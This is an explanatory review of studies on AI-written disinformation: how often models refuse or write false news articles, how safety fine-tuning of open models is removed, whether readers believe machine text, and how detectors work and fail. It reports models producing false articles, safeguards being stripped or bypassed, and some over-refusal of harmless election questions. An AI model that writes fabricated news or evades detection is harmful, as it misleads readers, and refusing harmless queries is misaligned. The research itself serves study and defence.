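A developer who trains a model to follow instructions can also train it to refuse some. Williams and colleagues tested 13 models, and only three explicitly refused more than 10% of requests: Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers used no tricks to get around refusals. Overall, the models refused 12.4% of the requests about members of parliament and 6.8% of those about voting.

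Models that refused the malicious requests generally also refused some of 50 harmless questions about elections. The three cautious models refused more often when the request asked for a right-wing voice than for a left-wing one, and more often when the story was about a woman or a Labour politician. Newer or larger versions were not stricter, and Llama 3 refused far less often than Llama 2.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, a downloadable model with 70 billion parameters, would write whole articles based on false claims. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false in 2025 and turned them into 440 requests in eight languages. Native speakers judged whether the models had written each article or refused. Both models wrote most of the articles. Llama refused most often when the claims were about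 the United States, but it still wrote 68% of those articles when asked in English.

The models complied with the same requests more often in some languages than in others. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the requested false stories about Cameroon when asked in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu. Llama wrote nearly everything requested in Nepali. Khan and colleagues then put other countries' names into the requests, ran Llama on all 195, and used Llama again to judge whether each response complied. In English, the compliance rate ranged from about 65% for Australia to 83% for Eswatini, and it tended to be higher for less developed countries.

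These figures measure how often the models would write the articles, and Khan and colleagues did not rate how persuasive the articles were. The figures also overstate how often a model recognizes a claim as false and helps anyway. Both models date from 2024 and the claims from 2025, so the models often had no way to recognize a claim as false. One request was for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a named country. A reporter might request the same article during a real outbreak, and a model that refused would be useless for that work.

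Khan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests before they reach the model. Three generations of Meta's Llama Guard flagged 4%, 6% and 43% of the English requests. Most of the jump came from a new category for defamation, which doesn't cover false claims that defame nobody, such as a claim that employment is falling. The newest version flagged only 9% of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

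The second remedy was to search the web for evidence and let the model write only if reliable sources supported the claim. This reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%. It also blocked many true articles, because the search often found no clear confirmation. Without this check, the model had written almost all the true articles requested. Khan and colleagues suggest that models might write news only from verifiable sources, with an exemption for verified journalists. Their results indicate that such a rule would also block true stories, especially those from places with little coverage online.

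More recent chatbots still write false articles. Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, reports an investigation in which the biggest chatbots could be used to produce convincing ones, and ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate. The same month, Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The two findings are compatible because the test consisted of queries about a false story, and a chatbot that answers such a query correctly may still write the story if asked.

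### Downloadable models

A refusal protects against misuse only while the developer controls the model. Williams and colleagues attribute refusals to the safety fine-tuning that follows the main training, and anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it again. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* reports that attempts to remove the safety limits of open models succeeded 80% of the time. Williams and colleagues ran several of their models on their own computers, where no company can see the requests or close the account, and note that many disinformation operations may choose to do the same.

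Such operators used to have to accept lower quality. *Sword and Shield* (2025), an experiment in which some participants played the part of disinformers, describes the uncensored models available to malicious actors as typically outdated and weak on current affairs. The chatbot in the experiment had a different drawback. When one group asked it to include false information, it added a disclaimer saying the information was made up, and a careless user might have published that disclaimer with the story.

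The loss of quality is probably a smaller obstacle now. Llama 3.3 wrote most of the false articles in the study by Khan and colleagues with its safety training intact, so users would seldom have needed to remove that training. A model without recent information can still write about a recent event if the request describes it, and it doesn't need recent information to write about an invented one.

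Anyone who wants a specialised tool can also still fine-tune a model. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that propagandists might adapt a small model to persuasion, since this is likely to be cheaper than building a large one, though how much cheaper was uncertain. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026), which uses generated disinformation to help find real disinformation, warns that its method could encourage others to fine-tune models for writing it. The paper leaves open whether anyone should publish such models, a question similar to the one OpenAI faced with GPT-2.

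## Whether readers believe machine-written news

A propagandist who gets a suitable article from a language model still needs people to believe it. Researchers have tested this in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some asked people whether a person or a machine had written a text, some asked whether the text was credible, and some checked whether people agreed with its claims after reading it.

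Whether readers think a person wrote an article, whether they believe it, and whether it changes what they do are separate questions. A reader may guess correctly that software wrote a company's earnings report and still trust the figures. Another may take a false story for a journalist's work but assume the journalist got it wrong. A third may believe a story about a politician's bribe and still vote for the politician. Fooling people about authorship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deceiving them, though it presumably helps.

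### GPT-2 against *The New York Times*

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a digital-rights advocate, tested GPT-2's news stories on readers in the summer of 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full model. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a *New York Times* report about a news conference called by a North Korean ambassador to protest the American seizure of a cargo ship, and the model wrote the rest. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the medium, large and full models each wrote 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. About 500 people took part for each model size.

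About 66% of readers found the medium GPT-2 model's stories credible. For the large and full models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the result for the real *New York Times* article. About a quarter of readers did not find the real article credible, so matching its result is less impressive than it sounds. Every GPT-2 story also opened with at least one sentence by a *Times* reporter.

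The *Appendix* (2020) to the published study includes the stories, and they are worse than the percentages suggest. In one by the medium model, "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Another makes the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a committee that doesn't exist. Oddly, the researchers give both mistakes as examples of what they filtered out. In a story by the large model, South Korea approves the export of ten ballistic missiles to North Korea. Errors like these suggest that readers who found the stories credible didn't check them carefully.

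Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) published this test as the first of three experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. Brundage worked for OpenAI, which also provided early access to the models. The researchers concluded that people largely cannot distinguish AI-written text from human-written text, but their evidence is indirect. The questionnaires for the first two experiments had no question about who or what wrote the story. The researchers inferred their conclusion from credibility ratings, which were about the same for GPT-2's text as for a reporter's.

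### Stories that nobody picked

In October 2019, Kreps and McCain tested GPT-2 without an editor hand-picking its stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the same three models, all from the first sentence of the North Korea report. A short program deleted advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished endings, but nobody removed a story for being bad. About 200 people per model then each read a different story.

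Solaiman and colleagues give the average credibility as 6.07 out of 10 for the medium model, 6.72 for the large one and 6.91 for the full one. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10, so the midpoint is 5.5. A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average answer of almost 3, which means "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear.

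The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, though 19 of 200 readers gave the full model full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the large model.

The lowest score is in some doubt. Williams and colleagues, citing the published study, give the medium model 6.65 instead of 6.07, which would mean that size hardly mattered. The *Appendix*, which compares the whole spread of scores rather than the averages, fits the lower figure better. It finds a large gap between the medium model and both larger ones, but almost none between the large model and the full one. Either way, doubling the size from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made very little difference to readers.

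### How readers excused errors

Kreps and McCain also asked these readers what they were thinking about when they judged the story. Many said they couldn't follow its logic, and several suspected fake news. One pointed out that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But nobody suggested that a machine had written it. These answers are better evidence than the credibility ratings of whether readers thought the story had a human author, although people who weren't thinking about machines in 2019 were unlikely to bring them up.

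According to Solaiman and colleagues, readers who noticed inaccuracies or missing sources still often based their rating on whether the story was plausible. "All bets are off with Trump as president," one wrote. Others trusted a story because it contained "specifics and quotes", cited officials from several countries, or stuck to facts and left out opinions. GPT-2 could imitate these features of news writing for any event, including one that never happened.

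These answers help explain why the larger models gained so little. Their stories were more accurate, but believability and clarity varied less between the models, and readers cared more about believability than accuracy. The subject probably mattered too, because few Americans know the name of North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations and so had little chance of catching an invented one. Readers would have been harder to fool with a story about their own town.

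### Partisan stories and policy views

The second of the three published experiments used a subject on which Americans already had firm opinions. In September 2019, 1,506 people read a story about a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the US border. Some read a real story from the left-leaning HuffPost, the Associated Press or the right-leaning Fox News. Others read the full GPT-2's continuation of one of these stories, which two people had ranked the best of 20. A third group read the same continuation with a warning that it might contain false or misleading information, including AI-generated content.

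Even the continuations picked as the best of 20 wandered badly. The one based on the Associated Press story ends with a meeting held by Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko, and the one based on a Fox News story mentions law enforcement inside NASA.

Democrats were generally more sceptical of the stories than Republicans were, particularly of GPT-2's text, and the warning influenced them more. People who read news online every day were better at telling GPT-2's stories from real ones, and college graduates were less credulous than others. The stories barely changed people's opinions on policy. Republicans strongly supported expanding the wall on the Mexican border and Democrats opposed it, regardless of what they had read or how credible they found it.

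The design of this experiment limits what it can show about persuasion, though its results often reassure people who think the danger is exaggerated. Every participant read a story about the caravan, so there was no comparison group that had read nothing. If the real stories and GPT-2's had shifted opinion by the same amount, the groups would still have looked alike. The stories also didn't argue for anything, and a report that migrants have arrived in Tijuana gives a reader no particular reason to change their mind about the wall.

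The first experiment asked for people's views of North Korea before and after reading, which is a better test of whether reading changed their minds. Kreps and colleagues conclude from their experiments that reading the text does little to change policy views. That is plausible for a single story on a subject people have heard about for years.

### Grover's propaganda

To test machine-written propaganda, Grover's developers took articles from known propaganda websites and had the largest Grover model write new versions, given only the original's headline and other details such as its date and website. They did the same with articles from reputable outlets. Three people rated each article from 1 to 3, covering 100 originals and 100 machine-written versions from each type of source.

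The average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 for the original propaganda to 2.42 for Grover's versions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). But Grover's imitations of reputable news scored lower than the real articles. Grover was trained on articles from thousands of news sites, so its rewriting seems to have brought the propaganda closer to the standard of ordinary news, though not quite up to it.

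The ratings are weak evidence of whether anyone believed the articles. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, and the developers had worded the question to emphasise style. A separate question covered whether the content made sense. Grover's articles also fit the headlines less closely, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Whether people could spot GPT-3's articles

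For its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI tested whether readers could tell machine-written news from news written by people. It had models of eight sizes write articles from the headlines and subtitles of 25 short news articles, with three other articles as examples to imitate. About 80 Americans per model then judged whether a person or a machine had written each text. Random guesses would be right half the time.

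| Model | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| A deliberately bad model | 86% |
| GPT-3 design, 125 million parameters | 76% |
| GPT-3 design, 1.3 billion parameters | 62% |
| GPT-3 design, 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| Full GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 52% |

The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is the closest in size to the full GPT-2, though it was trained on much more text. Readers could still often recognise its articles, but they did little better than chance with those from the full GPT-3. Only 12% recognised the full model's article about a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written. A second test used articles of about 500 words, long enough that a model's text could become incoherent, and readers' accuracy with the full GPT-3 was again 52%.

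People are better at spotting machine-written text after some preparation. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ippolito and others in which paid online workers did about as well as chance, while university students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better. Software that highlights unlikely words can also help. Ippolito and others found that text produced by top-k sampling fooled people more often than text produced by nucleus sampling or by drawing from the full list of words. This makes sense if people mainly look for odd words, because top-k sampling removes most of them. Detection software generally caught top-k text more easily than the other two kinds.

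### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared readers of machine-written propaganda with people who had read nothing, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers chose six articles from real covert campaigns, each between 151 and 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to operations probably aligned with Iran or Russia. They summed up the main point of each article in a sentence. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed money to the US–Mexico border wall, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

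For each subject, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per subject, 18 in all. The researchers discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long, so the process was close to the unattended production that OpenAI had feared.

Researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Each respondent first rated their agreement with four of six claims without reading about them. They then read an article on each of the other two, written by either GPT-3 or propagandists, and rated those claims too.

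| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, leaving out two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts, best article on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles, which took very little human work, raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83% of the 23-point increase from the real propaganda. The effects were similar across political groups and regardless of how closely people followed the news. Most of GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals, but a few weak ones lowered the average.

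A person could narrow the gap between GPT-3 and the real propaganda in two ways. The first was to read the output and remove the two articles out of 18 that never made the intended claim. The second was to improve the prompt. The original propaganda contained typing and grammatical errors, perhaps because its writers weren't native speakers, so the researchers corrected the examples and stated the claim in plain English. With either change, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

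The 52.7% figure needs more caution because it counts only the article on each subject that persuaded the most people in the survey, and a propagandist couldn't know which one that was without running a similar survey. Choosing the best article after seeing the results also favors articles that did well partly by luck. If readers were spread evenly over one original and six GPT-3 articles per subject, each article had about 390 readers, and chance alone would raise the best of three equally good articles by about two points. GPT-3 with a good editor may well have matched the propagandists, but the evidence that it beat them is weaker.

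Goldstein and colleagues saw another possible bias. They had prompted GPT-3 with the claim they later asked readers about, which might have given it an advantage over an original that made several points. They therefore also asked whether the articles were trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the original propaganda. Only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, but 47.4% agreed with its claim. Some had agreed before reading, but an article evidently doesn't need most readers to trust it to change what many of them say they believe.

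### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kreps and colleagues found almost no effect on opinions, while Goldstein and colleagues found that agreement nearly doubled. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Both asked about the border wall, but Kreps and colleagues asked whether people wanted more of it, while Goldstein and colleagues asked whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for it. Someone can fully believe an article's claim about Saudi funding without changing their view of the wall.

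People had also heard much more about some of these topics than others. Most Americans in 2019 had heard hundreds of arguments about immigration, so one more story could add little. But hardly anyone had an opinion on Saudi funding for the wall, and the article was probably the only information many respondents had ever seen on the subject, so it would be strange if it had no effect.

This suggests that a language model is more useful to a propagandist for planting new claims than for converting opponents. A false report that a polling station has closed, for example, can keep people from voting even if it doesn't change their politics.

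### What a survey taken just after reading cannot show

Goldstein and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a claim right after they had read an article that made it. Some respondents may have reported what the article said without deciding whether they believed it. Even those who were convinced may have forgotten the claim a week later, and the researchers didn't survey them again to check. The survey also can't show whether they would have repeated the claim or acted on it.

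The respondents were also unusually attentive. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, and they gave every respondent an article to read. Most people who came across the same article on a phone would never have opened it. Those who did might have seen an unfamiliar website's name or a reply calling the story false. A later survey used articles from DC Weekly, a propaganda site that used a language model. This made the material more realistic, but respondents still read it under survey conditions.

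Goldstein and colleagues say their estimates may be a lower bound on how persuasive models are compared with human propagandists, because newer models write better and a campaign can show people many articles instead of one. The first reason has turned out to be sound, but later results on repetition are less clear about whether many articles persuade more than one.

When researchers ask people for their views before and after reading, as Kreps and colleagues did about North Korea, the measured change may depend on when the first rating comes. *Just the Facts* (2026) discusses this problem in experiments where a chatbot tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. In the original version, participants explained the theory and their evidence for it before giving their first rating, and explaining a belief can itself expose gaps in it.

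Propagandists may not be trying to change readers' minds. Kreps and McCain point out in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation during the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench existing attitudes. A propagandist might also produce so much noise that people stop listening to the news. A survey about a single article could not detect either effect.

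### Recognising newer models

Williams and colleagues ran the most extensive recent test of whether readers can tell AI writing from human writing, in the second part of their 2025 study of election disinformation. They recruited 2,340 people in Britain between March and June 2024. Each person saw items from one of the 13 models mixed with items written by people, and labelled every item as human or AI. Each stage of the imagined campaign had 15 items of each kind.

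Participants labelled Llama 3's items as human-written 62% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 59% of the time. Nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time on average. GPT-2 was one of the two that passed least often. The odds that a participant would label an item as human-written were about 3.5 times as high for Llama 3 as for GPT-2, which implies that GPT-2 passed roughly a third of the time.

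Williams and colleagues call items indiscernible from human writing if they pass as human more than half the time. That threshold is a little arbitrary, since the rate that matters is how often people accept real human writing as human. By that stricter comparison, only Llama 3 and Gemini did better than the human writers overall. Participants probably assumed that about half the items came from a machine, so each time a model fooled them, they became more likely to mistake a person's writing for a machine's. Human items were accepted least often when they appeared alongside the most convincing models, so good machine text may also make people doubt genuine human writing.

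Models beat the human writers most often in news. Williams and colleagues suggest that news is easy to imitate because its style is fixed and polished. But the news items were only two sentences long, which was too short for GPT-2 to lose direction as it usually does and gave readers little to go on. Readers saw 15 items from one model, though, which made repeated phrases easier to notice. Age, education and gender made little or no difference to people's judgements. The models were much weaker than those available in 2026, so people would probably do no better today.

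A reader who can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text may still recognise that it is false. Williams and colleagues cite two studies of this. In the first, by Spitale and others, 697 people judged tweets by GPT-3 and by real users on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Participants couldn't tell the two apart, and they were slightly worse at recognising false tweets as false when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.92 for those by people. In the second, by Bashardoust and others, readers considered AI-generated fake news less accurate than fake news by people. The advantage of machine text, if there is one, is evidently small and depends on the material.

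### Persuasion and repetition since GPT-3

Evidence that language models can persuade people has grown a lot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several studies found that AI-generated content influenced beliefs at least as effectively as non-expert humans did. For fixed texts, such as articles, models could match human experts. In one experiment, people changed their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after interacting with an AI system and by 9 points after interacting with other people. Trivia is an easy case because few people have strong convictions about it. These experiments mostly measured what people said they believed before and after, and many used conversations, in which a chatbot can answer objections that an article can't.

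Larger models were more persuasive in these studies, but this trend may not continue indefinitely. Williams and colleagues describe a comparison of 24 models by Hackenburg and others, in which larger models were only marginally more persuasive. Their advantage came mainly from being more coherent and staying on topic, which were GPT-2's main difficulties in writing propaganda. Once a model can do both, further improvements may add less to the persuasiveness of a short written message. In another experiment by Hackenburg and others, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the individual reader were persuasive, but not significantly more so than untailored ones.

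A propagandist can also use a language model to repeat one message in many forms. People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before, and campaigns exploit this by posting the same text from many accounts. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether paraphrases work better than copies. They had an OpenAI model rewrite posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election and the other that an elite had planned the Covid-19 pandemic for profit. The rewritten posts used a much more varied vocabulary and kept most of the meaning.

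In an experiment with 1,200 people, neither the copies nor the paraphrases significantly increased belief in the false claims overall. Compared with people who read unrelated posts, readers of the paraphrases thought more people agreed with the broader story. Copies had no significant effect on this, but the difference between copies and paraphrases wasn't significant either. Copies, but not paraphrases, made people less willing to share the posts, perhaps because the repetition looked like a campaign.

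Republicans' belief in the exact claims rose more than Democrats' after they read the paraphrases. Dash and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the result only just reached statistical significance, so it needs confirmation. The weak overall effect fits the contrast between the two earlier studies. By 2025 most Americans had already made up their minds about the 2020 election, and average belief in the claims was low. Dash and colleagues point out that repetition increases belief most when people are unsure whether a claim is true. The posts also repeated arguments that many participants had already heard, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to a new scandal reported by dozens of apparently independent websites.

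### What happens when readers are warned

If readers can't recognise machine-made news, one response is to warn them. Kreps and colleagues put a warning on individual stories. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a general warning with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other showed real pictures and asked which countries they were taken in.

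The first quiz was deliberately hard, and readers got 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the other quiz. Afterwards they were considerably more worried about disinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). Their trust in news sources fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations on a combined index. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, reported a fall of 0.1. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which ran the quiz, also fell.

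Yet these readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% over the next three days. After five months, the share still subscribing was about 1.1 percentage points higher, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which all news becomes less reliable as false material becomes harder to recognise, but a careful newspaper loses less reliability than its competitors. It therefore becomes relatively more valuable, even if readers trust it less than before.

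The quiz used pictures, and about 94% of the people who took it were already subscribers, so the result may not apply to text or to people who get their news mostly from social media. It also measured how readers felt about news, not whether they had become better at recognising false stories. In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample and found no effect on concern about misinformation.

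## Detecting machine-written news

Readers often fail to recognise machine-written news, but software can use evidence that a reader would never notice. A detector can count how often each word appears in an article, or use a language model to calculate each word's probability. GPT-2's articles had detectable patterns in both measures even when they read well, and many of these patterns came from the way the program sampled each token.

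### Why sampling leaves traces

A language model trains on text that people wrote, but when it generates an article, it has to continue its own text. An odd word early on creates a context that was rare in training, which makes further odd words more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias. To look for it, Zellers and colleagues used the largest Grover model to calculate perplexity at each position in news articles. Articles that Grover wrote by sampling from its full vocabulary had higher perplexity than human articles, and the gap grew with length.

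Nucleus sampling reduces this drift by cutting off the unlikely tokens, but it leaves another trace, because people sometimes choose those tokens and the program never does. If the model's probabilities are about right, a person's next token falls within the top p of the probability with a chance of about p. The chance that all n tokens of a human text do so is then about pⁿ.

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.96 excludes tokens from the bottom 4% of the model's probability distribution, whereas a human article of 500 tokens should contain roughly 20 of them. The chance that a human text contains none is 1.7% at 100 tokens and about one in 730 million at 500. In principle, a detector can therefore identify machine-written text with near certainty from a few paragraphs.

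The gap left by top-p sampling is harder to detect in practice, because the detector needs to know where the generator cut off the unlikely tokens. That depends on the model, the value of p and the prompt, which the detector usually doesn't have. A different model ranks the tokens differently, so it shows the gap less clearly. Grover's articles were hardest to detect when p was a little below 1, where the cut removed little of the probability but still prevented most of the drift away from human-like text.

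Top-k sampling leaves a more obvious trace. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) found that with k = 40, GPT-2 put up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens. In human text and text from the other two sampling methods, that share is spread over at least 1,100 tokens. They trained a separate detector for each method on 250,000 passages by the second-largest GPT-2 and 250,000 from the web, then compared the detectors with university students who had practised on ten examples. Each passage had 192 tokens, and guessing would be right half the time.

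| Sampling method | Trained detector | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Full list | 79% | 71% |

The students did worst on the top-k passages, which the software detected most easily because it could measure their distorted word counts. The students saw only 50 passages per method, so the difference between 77% and 71% may be due to chance.

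### GLTR

A tool could point out the lack of rare words to people who overlook it. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) described one in *GLTR*, a program that colours each word of a text by its rank among a language model's predictions. The ten most likely words at each point are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red and all others purple. They ran the unicorn article through it, with predictions from the smallest GPT-2. GPT-2's part of the article had no purple words and very few red ones, while a *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had many more of both.

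Gehrmann and colleagues tested the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, and accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The students had a short tutorial between the rounds, and no comparison group did the second round without colours. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the tutorial or to practice.

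The tool also drew the students' attention to habits of style, such as GPT-2 repeating "Pérez" where a person would eventually have written "he".

A program can use the colours without a human reader. Gehrmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the share of words in each colour. It gave a machine-written text a higher score than a human one 87% of the time, compared with 63% for a classifier that used word counts. But when Ippolito and colleagues tried the same four shares, the result was 52% to 56%, little better than chance. They suspect that the original test was easier because its human texts were children's stories, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles, whereas theirs were web pages of the kind GPT-2 had learned from. A detector's accuracy depends on the human texts it is tested on, and published figures seldom apply to other material.

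### OpenAI's detectors

OpenAI's first detector was about as simple as a detector can be. It gave a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then added up the weights for a text. Solaiman and colleagues report its accuracy on an equal mixture of GPT-2's output and web pages:

| Sampling method | Smallest GPT-2 | Full GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 88% | 74% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 97% | 93% |

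Text from the larger model was harder to recognise with either sampling method. An even simpler approach, which flagged a text if the full GPT-2 assigned it a high enough probability, was right 83% to 85% of the time on top-k text.

OpenAI then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that Facebook had trained to fill in missing words from the text on either side. The resulting detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It needed about 70 English words to get above 90%, which is short enough for news articles but longer than many social media posts. It did better on short texts when OpenAI trained it on passages of varying length.

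A detector's accuracy depended heavily on the text used to train it. One trained on the full GPT-2's top-k text was about 99% accurate on other top-k text, but only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on text sampled from the full list of possible next words. A detector trained on text from nucleus sampling was 94% to 97% accurate whichever method had produced the test passages. Detectors trained on text from a large GPT-2 also worked well on text from smaller versions, but those trained on text from a small version did worse on text from larger ones.

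Fine-tuning the generator also made detection harder. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of the detector based on the original model's probabilities fell to 76%. Similarly, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on extremist texts, and Grover classified most of the output as human-written. But Grover almost never flagged human writing, so its few flags were useful evidence that a text was machine-written.

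Suppose a detector catches only 2% of machine-written posts but wrongly flags one human-written post in 1,000. An account with 1,000 machine-written posts would get about 20 flags, while an account with 1,000 human-written posts would get about one. An investigator would still be unsure about most of the individual posts but would have good reason to look at the first account.

### Grover as a detector

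Zellers and colleagues had built Grover partly to detect articles like those it generated. They trained it on 5,000 articles by people and 5,000 by the largest version of Grover, then tested it on others. They did the same with GPT-2, BERT (the Google model on which RoBERTa is based) and FastText, which uses only words and short phrases.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on the largest Grover's articles |
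|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% |

The paper's summary gives Grover's accuracy as 92% and the best alternative's as 73%, though the best alternative in its table reaches only 70.1%. More than half of this gap comes from size, since none of the alternatives was as large as the largest Grover. Among models with about 350 million parameters, Grover led GPT-2 by nine points, and among the smallest models it led by fewer than four. Grover also had the advantage of being trained on news.

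Detection accuracy depended heavily on having training articles from the generator being detected. With only a few articles from the largest Grover model, accuracy stayed around 50%. When Zellers and colleagues added thousands from the medium-sized Grover, it rose to about 78%. A platform facing a new propaganda site would probably also have few articles from the site's generator at first. The task was much easier when the detector compared a real and a machine-written article with the same headline. It then identified the machine-written one 98.8% of the time, but nobody outside an experiment has such pairs.

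Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover itself was the best defence against Grover, and used this to argue for publishing such generators. They thought a model of the same kind could best detect the cutoff below which the generator excluded unlikely words. OpenAI, however, found that RoBERTa, which can't easily write articles, consistently detected GPT-2's text better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal size. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that reading text in both directions helps a detector, though it is of little use for writing.

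The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the Grover experiment, GPT-2 beat BERT by only two points at the medium size. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained much more, which could easily reverse such a small lead. OpenAI also tested on web pages instead of news.

More recent evidence is against a general rule that models recognise their own writing best. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models judge 1,000 human texts and texts by all 15 models. Some models did slightly better on their own texts than on those of other models from the same period, and some did slightly worse. The capability of the detecting model mattered far more. Yuan and colleagues only asked the models for a verdict and did not fine-tune them, so their study did not repeat the Grover experiment.

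### What a flag means when machine text is rare

All these tests used equal numbers of human-written and machine-written texts. The proportions are different in real news, which greatly affects how likely a flagged text is to be machine-written.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written articles and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged articles would be machine-written, so a platform that removed every flagged article would remove about five human-written articles for each machine-written one.

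In general, if r is the share of articles that are machine-written, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human articles that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

When few articles are machine-written, the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Catching all 100 machine-written articles instead of 95 would raise the share of correct flags only from 16% to 17%. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of human-written articles instead of 5% would raise it to about 91%. OpenAI considered its detector's 95% detection rate too low to rely on alone, and recommended combining the detector with human judgement and information about accounts.

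*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. It also cites an audit by Russell and others of 186,000 articles published in American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. The same 95% accurate detector's flags would be correct about 65% of the time if 9% of texts were machine-written, and about 86% of the time if 24% were.

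An unreliable detector can still be used to estimate how common machine text is if its error rates are known. In the first example, it flagged 5.9% of the articles. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.90, the difference between the rates at which it flags machine and human articles, gives the correct answer of 1%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction. They use pages from before 2022 to measure how often each detector flags human writing. The correction works only for totals and can't be used to identify which articles to remove.

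### Machine-written does not mean false

A correct flag shows only that a machine wrote the article, not whether the article is true. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a detector could also tell true machine-written statements from false ones. They had Grover add answers to questions about CNN articles, discarded the 29% that were nonsensical and checked whether the rest were true. They then trained Grover's detector to separate the true answers from the false ones.

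The detector was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common verdict. This probably overstates its ability. An answer counted as false if any part of it was wrong, so false answers tended to be longer, and a program that looked only at length scored 56%. On answers of up to ten words, the detector scored 62%.

In a second test, the researchers reversed the meaning of statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting "not" and "no". With two changes per article, the detector was right 53% of the time, and with ten changes, only 65%. By contrast, it was 95% accurate at detecting whether a single sentence by GPT-2 followed 500 words by a journalist.

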